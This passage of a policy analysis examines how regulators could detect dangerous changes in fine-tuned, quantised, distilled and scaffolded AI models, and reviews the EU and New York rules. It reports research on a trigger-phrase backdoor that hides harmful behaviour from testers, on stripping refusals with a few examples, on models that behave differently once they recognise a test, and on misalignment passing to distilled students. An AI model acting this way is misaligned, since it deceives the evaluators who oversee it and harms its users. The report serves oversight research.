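Williams and colleagues also sketch a test that would exclude most modifiers. It would apply only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier has knowingly weakened the model's safeguards significantly or has another reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement at tasks in a high-risk field, or substantial compute use. Modifiers who meet the test would have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable or that they have taken effective precautions.

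This would cover someone who trained a regulated model on ten harmful examples, whatever the cost, and someone who deliberately made a model much better at biology. A company that weakened its model by training on Alpaca would probably be exempt unless it noticed the problem, and so would one that accidentally caused emergent misalignment.

Exempting accidental changes in dangerous behaviour spares people who make harmless modifications a lot of work. But, like EPA's reporting rule for nanoscale chemicals, it also gives companies a reason not to test. Requiring a short standard test of any modified version that a company distributes widely would reduce this problem at modest cost.

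Such a test would mainly catch mistakes. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave dangerously only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test questions without the phrase and 63.3% with it. A regulator that tested the model without the phrase would have found it nearly as safe as the original.

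## A proposal to measure how far a modified model's behaviour has changed

Compute is an inconsistent guide to risk, so a regulator might prefer to compare how the original and modified models behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It is one of six studies of general-purpose models by outside experts. The study does not state the Commission's position, but the JRC (2025) expects all six to inform work under the AI Act.

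The study describes two approaches. A regulator can test the original and modified models and calculate how much their behaviour differs. Or it can predict the difference from proxies such as cost, compute and the amount of data, which requires fewer resources but only works if experiments have shown that the proxies predict behaviour. The study excludes scaffolding because scaffolding does not change the underlying model.

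### Capability profiles

For direct testing, Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four broad domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by the same four researchers, explains how to measure these levels. The method uses ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 test questions in which a language model has rated how much each question demands of each ability. To measure reasoning at a given level, an evaluator discards questions that demand more than that level of any other ability. The model's reasoning level is the one at which it answers half of the remaining questions correctly.

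Burden and colleagues suggest tying the levels to human ability, so that about one person in 10 can solve a task at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on. The highest levels would be hard to check, since confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a task would require testing about 100,000 people.

### Total change or largest change

Let O₁ to O₄ be the original model's levels in the four domains and A₁ to A₄ the altered model's. The study gives two ways to turn the differences into one number. The L1 distance adds them up:

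d₁ = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + |O₃ − A₃| + |O₄ − A₄|

The L∞ distance is the largest of them:

d∞ = max(|O₁ − A₁|, |O₂ − A₂|, |O₃ − A₃|, |O₄ − A₄|)

The table applies both to three invented modifications.

| Modification | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 0.3 in each of the four domains | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Gains 1.0 in one domain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loses 0.3 in each of the four domains | 1.2 | 0.3 |

L1 ranks the broad gain above the concentrated one, and L∞ does the opposite. With an L1 threshold of 1.1, the broad gain and the broad loss would each make the model count as new, but the concentrated gain would not. With an L∞ threshold of 0.5, only the concentrated gain would.

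The study recommends L1 because it includes every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up. For a safety regulator, L∞ is at least as useful. On the human scale, a gain of 0.3 means that the model can now solve tasks that about half as many people can solve, and a gain of 1.0 means a tenth as many. The larger gain in one domain seems more likely to create a new danger. A regulator could also use both distances and reassess a model that exceeds either threshold.

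Neither distance separates gains from losses, so a model that quantisation has made worse at everything can score the same as one that has improved at everything. Losses matter if people rely on the model, but they rarely justify a new review of dangerous capabilities. Keeping the plus or minus sign on each change in score would solve this.

### Comparing the models answer by answer

Two models can have identical profiles and still get different questions wrong. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who developed it to study AI models that grade or train other models. The formula is:

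CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is that probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Adjusting for expected agreement is necessary because accurate models often agree even when they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions.

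Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with four options per question, and choose the same option on 84 of them. Observed agreement is 0.84. Two unrelated models would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would both be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds about 0.013. Expected agreement is therefore about 0.653, and CAPA is (0.84 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.54. The accuracy is the same as before, but 16 answers have changed. (The JRC study misprints the term for wrong options. The calculation here follows Goel and colleagues.)

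A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a score of 1 means they always give the same answer with complete confidence. The study proposes treating a modified model as new if its CAPA score with the original falls below a fixed threshold.

A fixed threshold can make an exact copy of a model count as changed, because the recommended version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For example, if a model always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, which is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0, as if the models were unrelated. This is an extreme case, but any model that is less than fully confident scores below 1 against itself. A regulator should compare the modified model's score with the score that the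 original gets against its own copy, or count only each model's top answer, which discards some information.

CAPA also depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses. That makes it suitable for detecting changes in a particular field. But Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because such models are defined by their range of abilities.

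### Changes that the profile would miss

The study sets no threshold for either measure. It calls the choice a matter of policy and suggests finding out how many modified models each possible threshold would classify as new before choosing one. That would help a regulator estimate its workload, but the regulator would also need to know which dangerous modifications fall below each threshold.

A profile of broad abilities changes little when a model improves at only a few specific tasks, as the study acknowledges. Fine-tuning can change one ability a lot while leaving others almost unchanged. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) describes a fine-tune that cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 33.5% to 3.7%, while its score on a common-sense test barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.6%. The four-domain profile would probably show that drop, since one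 domain covers quantitative reasoning. But no domain covers hacking or biology, so a model could improve a great deal at either without much change in its profile.

The profile is even less good at detecting the removal of refusals. If a modifier trains a model on ten harmful examples and leaves its abilities intact, both L1 and L∞ will be close to zero. CAPA on ordinary exam questions would probably also show little change. The proposal could therefore give one of its lowest scores to a modification known to make models much more dangerous.

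Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile but leave this to future work.

### Measuring propensities

Some of that work now exists. Propensities need different mathematics from capabilities, because more capability helps with a task or makes no difference, whereas a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. An investment adviser, for example, can be too reckless or too cautious. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a group that includes three authors of the JRC study, therefore give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If θ is the model's propensity, its probability of success is proportional to:

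σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steep it is. The product is high only when θ lies between the two limits. In the paper's experiments, propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

They tested only four propensities, one of which was a preference for red over blue. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the list to 28, with 8,376 test items. The list includes risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism but not willingness to comply with harmful requests, so the battery might not detect that a modification had removed a model's refusals. The items also need more work. When a language model judged which range of propensity levels each item called for, it matched the intended range exactly only 30.5% of the time, although both ends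 of its range were within one level of the intended ones 83.2% of the time.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) comes closer to what a regulator would need. Kaplan compared versions of two small open models on three propensities: seeking more resources or influence than a task requires, accepting human oversight, and refusing harmful requests. Each version answered every question twice to show how much the results varied when the model had not changed.

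This gives the smallest change that a test can reliably detect. For one model, 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. For a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so a threshold of 5 points would be meaningless on such a test. Halving the smallest detectable shift would take four times as many questions. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven propensities did not move even though two of them had clearly shifted, which is another reason to look at the largest change as well as the total.

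The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems gave harmful answers less often than the original on one safety benchmark and more often on another. A regulator would have to name the benchmarks in advance, because modifiers could otherwise choose whichever gave the most favourable result.

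### Which earlier version to compare with

The JRC study compares an altered model with "the original" but does not specify which version counts as the original after a series of changes. The choice of version can matter more than the choice of distance measure.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change from the previous version that exceeds a threshold. In the paper's invented example, the threshold is 10 percentage points, and one update cuts a medical model's rate of correctly recommending emergency care from 90% to 20%. If the developer reached the same 20% through ten updates that each lowered the rate by 7 points, no update would count as a shift.

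Adding up the changes at each step would detect this, which is what the study recommends using L1 for. But the total includes changes that later updates reverse, and it accumulates measurement error, because L1 counts every difference as positive. If error alone makes each version appear to differ from the last by 0.05 in each of four domains, the total after ten updates that change nothing will be 2.0.

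Comparing each version directly with the first release avoids both problems. But once one version is past the threshold, every later version probably will be too, so even trivial updates would each require a reassessment.

The best baseline is probably the last version that went through a full assessment. Small changes then add up until they reach the threshold, at which point the developer reassesses the model and that version becomes the new baseline. For this to work, only a full assessment should reset the baseline, not a brief check against the previous version.

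When several companies modify a model in turn, the last one may not have access to the assessed version. The original developer would have to publish the model's profile, and each modifier would have to pass it on with the model. A modifier could then measure its own version and compare the two profiles, if it used the same tests and settings.

Researchers and regulators may also need different baselines. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and compared it mainly with a version fine-tuned on correct advice, to isolate the effect of the harmful content. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct advice 79%, and the version trained on harmful advice 62%. The drop is about 16 points against the correct-advice version but 25 against the original. A regulator should normally use the original, because the whole fine-tune is what changed the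 product. (The difference between 87% and 79% was within the margin of error.)

The problem is hardest for a model that keeps learning from its users. The JRC study would give it the same behavioural test as any other modified model, but the developer could hardly run the test after every interaction. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose putting copies of the system through long simulated use before release and testing them at intervals, to help predict when a system in real use is heading towards dangerous behaviour. They acknowledge that this may fail if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour, and suggest that developers could stop a system from learning beyond the point where predictions are reliable.

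### Experiments on proxies

A regulator that wants to avoid testing every modified model needs proxies that predict the test results. The study lists cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as the number of weights altered. Not all of these apply to every method. According to the study, only strength applies to quantisation, so a compute threshold like the EU's would not detect it.

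According to the study, one formula probably couldn't cover every method. For instance, low-rank adaptation takes less compute than changing all the weights, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The study therefore proposes separate experiments on the most popular methods. Researchers would apply one method to several models, vary its settings systematically, and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If the settings predicted the change well enough, a regulator could convert its threshold for change in behaviour into a threshold for the settings. For example, the study suggests quantising GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. These are small, old models, and the results might not hold for current ones.

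Nobody appears to have published a full run of these experiments, but several studies have tested something similar to parts of them. Their results suggest that simple proxies may not work well.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) describes tests of several models before and after quantisation to 8 and 4 bits by three methods. GPTQ generally did less damage than the other two methods, while AWQ cut the performance of a 27-billion-parameter model by around 20%. Predicting the loss therefore requires knowing the method and the model as well as the number of bits. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) covers a more extreme case, in which each weight in most of the model can take only three values. The model lost much of its general knowledge but could still learn useful specialised tasks. The experiment used only one amount of retraining, 72.4 million tokens, so it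 cannot show how much of the loss more retraining would repair.

Gentler fine-tuning does not necessarily prevent changes in safety either. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduced the weight given to the fine-tuned part of a small model to a quarter of its earlier value. Every version tested still changed significantly in how often it complied with adversarial requests.

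Kaplan's experiment is the clearest test of compute as a proxy, although it measured propensities rather than capability profiles. Every fine-tune used 6,000 medical questions and the same amount of training, and only the share of harmful answers varied. The table shows the change in one model's answers on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the version trained only on correct advice.

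| Share of harmful answers | Reasoning switched on | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Compute was the same in every row, so it could not have predicted any of these differences. The share of harmful answers predicted them well, but only when the model answered without reasoning. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost unchanged. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an evaluator who tested only the default setting could approve a model that behaves much worse in use.

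The content of the training data therefore looks more promising than its quantity, but it is harder to use in a rule. Kaplan knew which answers were harmful because the dataset had been built that way, whereas a regulator would need someone to judge each modifier's data, and the harm may be subtle. Researchers would also have to repeat each fine-tune because, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out, models fine-tuned with the same recipe can behave differently.

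### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between the two as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. For example, a model might scheme in 5% of tests but in 25% of ordinary use, a gap of −20 percentage points. It would appear to meet a limit of 10% in tests while far exceeding it in ordinary use.

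A constant gap would do little harm when comparing two versions, because it would cancel out. But the gap can change too:

change in tests = change in ordinary use + change in the gap

Suppose the previous version schemed 12% of the time both in tests and in ordinary use. The new version would appear 7 points better in tests but be 13 points worse in ordinary use.

The gap may well change between versions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed families scored highest in its family. This shows that newer models are better at recognising tests when asked, but not that they behave differently when they recognise one.

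The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. That could partly be because the most obvious hazards look most like tests and are also the easiest to avoid. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described by Vishwarupe and colleagues, are stronger evidence of cause and effect. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, covert misbehaviour increased. Kaplan, however, found as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the rest.

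A regulator could reduce the problem by giving the original and modified models the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and checking whether the difference in behaviour between the two forms has changed. This is feasible for everyday requests but much harder for elaborate attack scenarios, which may have no realistic equivalent in ordinary use.

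## Distilled models

Distillation poses the opposite problem from nanoforms, whose composition stays the same while their behaviour may change. A student model may reproduce much of its teacher's behaviour without sharing any of its weights, or even having the same number of them. A regulator that compared the weights would conclude that the models were unrelated, and one that looked at training compute might find only a small model that needed little of it.

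### What the student learns from

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers to many questions and train the student to produce the same text. The developer needs only ordinary access to the teacher, such as a paid subscription.

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the teacher is completing a description of an animal and gives "leopard" 60% and "jaguar" 35%. If the teacher's answer is "leopard", a student trained on answers learns only that word. A student trained on probabilities also learns that "jaguar" was a reasonable choice. The usual method is to minimise

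D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. D is zero only when the two models agree on every token. The developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which companies rarely provide for closed models, so this method mainly suits companies that distil their own models or open-weight ones.

Developers can also train the student on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The student then learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Many companies hide or summarise these traces, partly to stop competitors from training on them.

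The student learns only from the teacher's outputs it receives. If a developer trains a student on a teacher's solutions to programming problems, the student gets no examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests. It could acquire the teacher's skill without its safeguards, so a safety assessment of the teacher is a poor substitute for one of the student.

### DeepSeek's distilled R1 models

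The best-documented case of distillation is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The Chinese company released it in January 2025 along with six much smaller distilled models. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning traces.

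For the largest student, Meta had published scores for the model that DeepSeek started from, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 77.0% | 94.5% |

The two companies ran the tests differently, and DeepSeek used a 500-problem subset of MATH, so the comparison is approximate.

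DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the distilled version scored 72.6%, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, and R1 scored 79.8%.

This training took very little compute. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on each of them twice, the 32-billion-parameter student needed about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly $1,700 of processor time at $2 an hour. Alibaba had trained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, so the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training compute would be about 750 times what DeepSeek used.

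These student models get their weights from Alibaba or Meta, but much of their reasoning comes from DeepSeek. If that reasoning turned out to be dangerous, a rule based on where the weights came from would lead a regulator to the wrong company.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training data never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

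A harmful trait also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The main condition is that *Subliminal Learning* found the effect only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change t to the teacher's weights creates the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jt. One training step that reduces the squared difference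 changes the student's weights by

s = ηJᵀJt

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s · t = η|Jt|²

which is never negative. To this approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's change or, at worst, leaves it no closer. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee disappears. (The calculation fits fine-tuned teachers best, since prompting a teacher does not change its weights.)

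Based on later experiments, however, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, the cheap form of fine-tuning that Harvey used for Tenet. If that is right, a developer that retrained all the weights might avoid the effect. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open-weight models, and its explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

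*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical set-up that uses low-rank adaptation, with 10,000 filtered samples and 50 questions to measure the trait. The dataset is small, but the traits are also simple. According to Nature Asia, the original study's researchers acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simplistic examples, and that nobody yet knows how more complex traits might pass between models.

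### Tracing a model's ancestry

Subliminal learning is of limited use for identifying a student's teacher. A company could give its model a harmless quirk, such as a fondness for an obscure bird, and look for the same quirk in a competitor's model. But the quirk passes reliably through unrelated data only between models with the same base, and an investigator who had both sets of weights could usually detect that relationship directly. If a company distilled Claude into a model it had trained from scratch, the quirk would probably not carry over that way, so its absence would prove very little.

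The student may also pick up a trait other than the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training a student on outputs from a teacher with one trait changed the probability of other traits. The student sometimes acquired a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. An investigator who tested the student only for the teacher's trait could miss the connection between the two models.

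The test can also reveal that two products with different names share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had the same initial weights, but not between most other pairs of different models.

Inspecting the training data is no more reliable. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw from the first numbers in its answers. This removed any pattern in their order, but 40% to 92% of the effect remained across four traits and three versions of a 160-million-parameter model. A reviewer would find nothing suspicious in any single sequence. Comparing the numbers statistically with those from an ordinary model might reveal a difference, but only if the reviewer knew which model to use.

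For now, a regulator needs the developer's records to learn which earlier models a model was derived from. Tests can cast doubt on those records but can rarely replace them.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover students explicitly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined two kinds of "frontier model". The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The second was a model distilled from one of the first kind, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

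The teacher's compute therefore determined whether the clause could apply, but the law did not add that compute to the student's total. The $5 million covered only the student's final training run, not the cost of generating the teacher's outputs.

The law firm Burgher Gray criticised this threshold in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), giving the example of a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then faces the full set of duties. But those duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, which a start-up with $30 million could hardly have done. The clause mainly affected companies that were already training very large models and also sold distilled versions.

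The definition of distillation was narrow. It covered supervised learning that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This left several gaps:

- A student as large as its teacher did not qualify.
- A developer could use the teacher to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is not normally considered supervised learning.
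- A student that matched its teacher only at hacking might not have had "similar" capabilities overall.

A developer might not know whether the clause applied, because AI companies often keep the size and training compute of their closed models secret.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition of a frontier model closely follows the one in California's SB 53 and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

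The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". If a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a teacher's outputs, the preceding model is the one that supplied the weights. The teacher's training compute does not count, even though the student's behaviour came from the teacher.

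### The EU's rules on synthetic data

The EU's guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute too. But the count for the systemic-risk threshold includes the compute a teacher uses to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is public. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10, and counts the compute used to generate all 100. The count for ordinary general-purpose models excludes this compute.

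DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells providers to count the original model's compute when they distil it. But under the guidelines, providers need not count the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". DLA Piper's conclusion may still be right for a company that distils its own model, because the guidelines mention distillation in explaining their broad view of a model's lifecycle. The student could then count as the same model as the teacher, and the teacher's duties would extend to it however little compute it used.

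The April 2025 draft would also have counted synthetic data. The AI Office recognised that a company using another firm's model, or buying a finished dataset, might not know how many outputs had been rejected, so it proposed to accept reasonable estimates. The final version added the exemption for public data, on the grounds that such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet.

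A company could use that exemption to lower its compute count by publishing its synthetic dataset before training on it and leaving out the compute that produced it. Few companies would want to give the data to their competitors, but publishing it would at least let outsiders examine it.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Suppose a teacher model uses 400 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. The training took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A second company has the teacher generate 4 trillion tokens and keeps the best 1 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training, so this step takes 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company then trains a 20-billion-parameter student from scratch on the tokens it kept and 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

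| Compute | EU systemic-risk test | RAISE Act, 2025 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | No | Only to decide whether the clause applies | No |
| Generating the outputs | Yes, unless they are public | No | Unclear |
| Training the student | Yes | Yes, as a cost | Yes |
| Student's total | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $1.5 million | 1.3 to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | $5 million | 10²⁶ FLOP |

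The student is below the threshold under all three rules. If the teacher's training compute counted, the total would exceed both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

The student would still be an ordinary general-purpose model in the EU, since its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. But the company could avoid even the duties for ordinary models by starting from someone else's 20-billion-parameter model, already trained on the 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training that model on the teacher's outputs would take only a tenth of its original compute, well below the one-third threshold.

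Adding all of the teacher's compute to the student's would create other problems. A tiny student that had learned only to correct grammar would count as one of the world's most advanced models if it had a large enough teacher. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include the teacher's own teachers. Almost every new model has learned something from older ones, because the internet now contains a lot of AI-generated text.

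A capability test addresses distilled models more directly than a compute threshold does. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. It notes that an early version of California's SB 1047 also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That could have included a strong student model. Lawmakers later replaced the performance test with a minimum cost, which would have excluded student models that were cheap to train.

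In the EU, the Commission can similarly designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The Commission could use this power for a well-known student model with millions of users, but it is less likely to notice an obscure one, because providers don't have to notify it about models below the compute threshold.

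### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

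The main 2026 example is Kimi K3, the model that Harvey modified to make Tenet. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The effect of distillation can't be measured for K3 as it was for DeepSeek's student models, because that would require a version of K3 trained without the Claude data.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations about distillation groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies provided no evidence.

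Both sides accept distillation itself. The agencies call it "a legitimate and useful technique", but object that the Chinese companies broke the terms of use and concealed who they were. Permission matters for contracts and trade policy, but it doesn't affect whether the student is dangerous, so a student needs the same safety tests whether or not its teacher's developer consented.

Some dates in the agencies' account also conflict. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but three of the models they list, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 and R1 might explain part of the discrepancy, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on outputs from any of the three.

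The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the trillions that companies use for pre-training, but DeepSeek transformed its student models with 800,000 samples that probably contained only about 4 billion tokens. At this scale, the EU's rule on synthetic data would add little to the compute count. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the earlier example generated 10 billion tokens, it would use 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the systemic-risk threshold.

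The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student gains less. This could create a new safety problem, because a student could learn errors that its developer doesn't know about and pass them on to its users. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also receive worse answers.

### Hidden teachers and several teachers

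A company that has broken a teacher model's terms of use has a reason to hide which teacher it used. In its template for the public summary of training data, the European Commission asks providers to name the general-purpose models they used to generate synthetic data. For such a company, an honest answer could amount to admitting a breach of contract. Modifiers below the one-third threshold do not have to publish a summary.

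A developer may also be unable to give a complete answer. If it buys a dataset or collects text from the internet, it may not know which model wrote what.

Students with several teachers are even harder to classify. The agencies list 18 model names from four American companies as sources for Moonshot's models. Two of the names appear to refer to the same Google image model, and another, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that anyone can download. If a student learned programming from one teacher and mathematics from another, neither teacher's assessment would cover the combination. Adding up the compute of all 18 wouldn't make sense either, since several probably passed on much the same abilities.

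A more practical trigger would be the use of a highly capable teacher. A developer that deliberately trained a student on a substantial number of outputs from a model with systemic risk would have to run a short set of capability and refusal tests on the student. This requirement would apply regardless of the student's training compute or number of teachers. New York's original clause was somewhat similar, but its $5 million minimum would have excluded cheap students such as DeepSeek's, even if their teacher had been large enough to qualify.

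The trigger would still depend on developers admitting which teacher models they used. A regulator could make that easier by keeping the names confidential, even from the teachers' owners. The owners would probably object, since they would want the names in order to sue.

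## The same model with tools, agents and more computing time

A company can make an AI product more capable without training anything, by improving the software around the model or letting the model work for longer. The weights and the training compute stay the same, so the improvement does not count toward the EU's one-third rule or the American compute thresholds.

### How capability rises while the weights stay fixed

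On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. When it is given tools, the surrounding software runs commands the model writes, such as a web search or a short program, and returns the results as new input. The model can then look up facts, do exact arithmetic and test its own code.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it may lose track of the early steps in a long task. Software can give it a memory by saving notes in a database or by replacing old parts of the conversation with a summary.

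Repeated sampling means letting the model try the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer and harder when it is to give medical advice.

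A model can also reason for longer before it answers. Each step it writes becomes input for the next, so the model has more chances to detect a mistake or try another approach.

Finally, several copies of a model can work as a team. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), copies shared their findings in a common folder. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many copies working separately. Another task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating copies got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate copies and 2,461 for the best human solution. Separate copies sometimes did better when they had little computing time or no clear measure of progress.

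### Converting gains into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement to finished models: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain:

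1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to perform equally well without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

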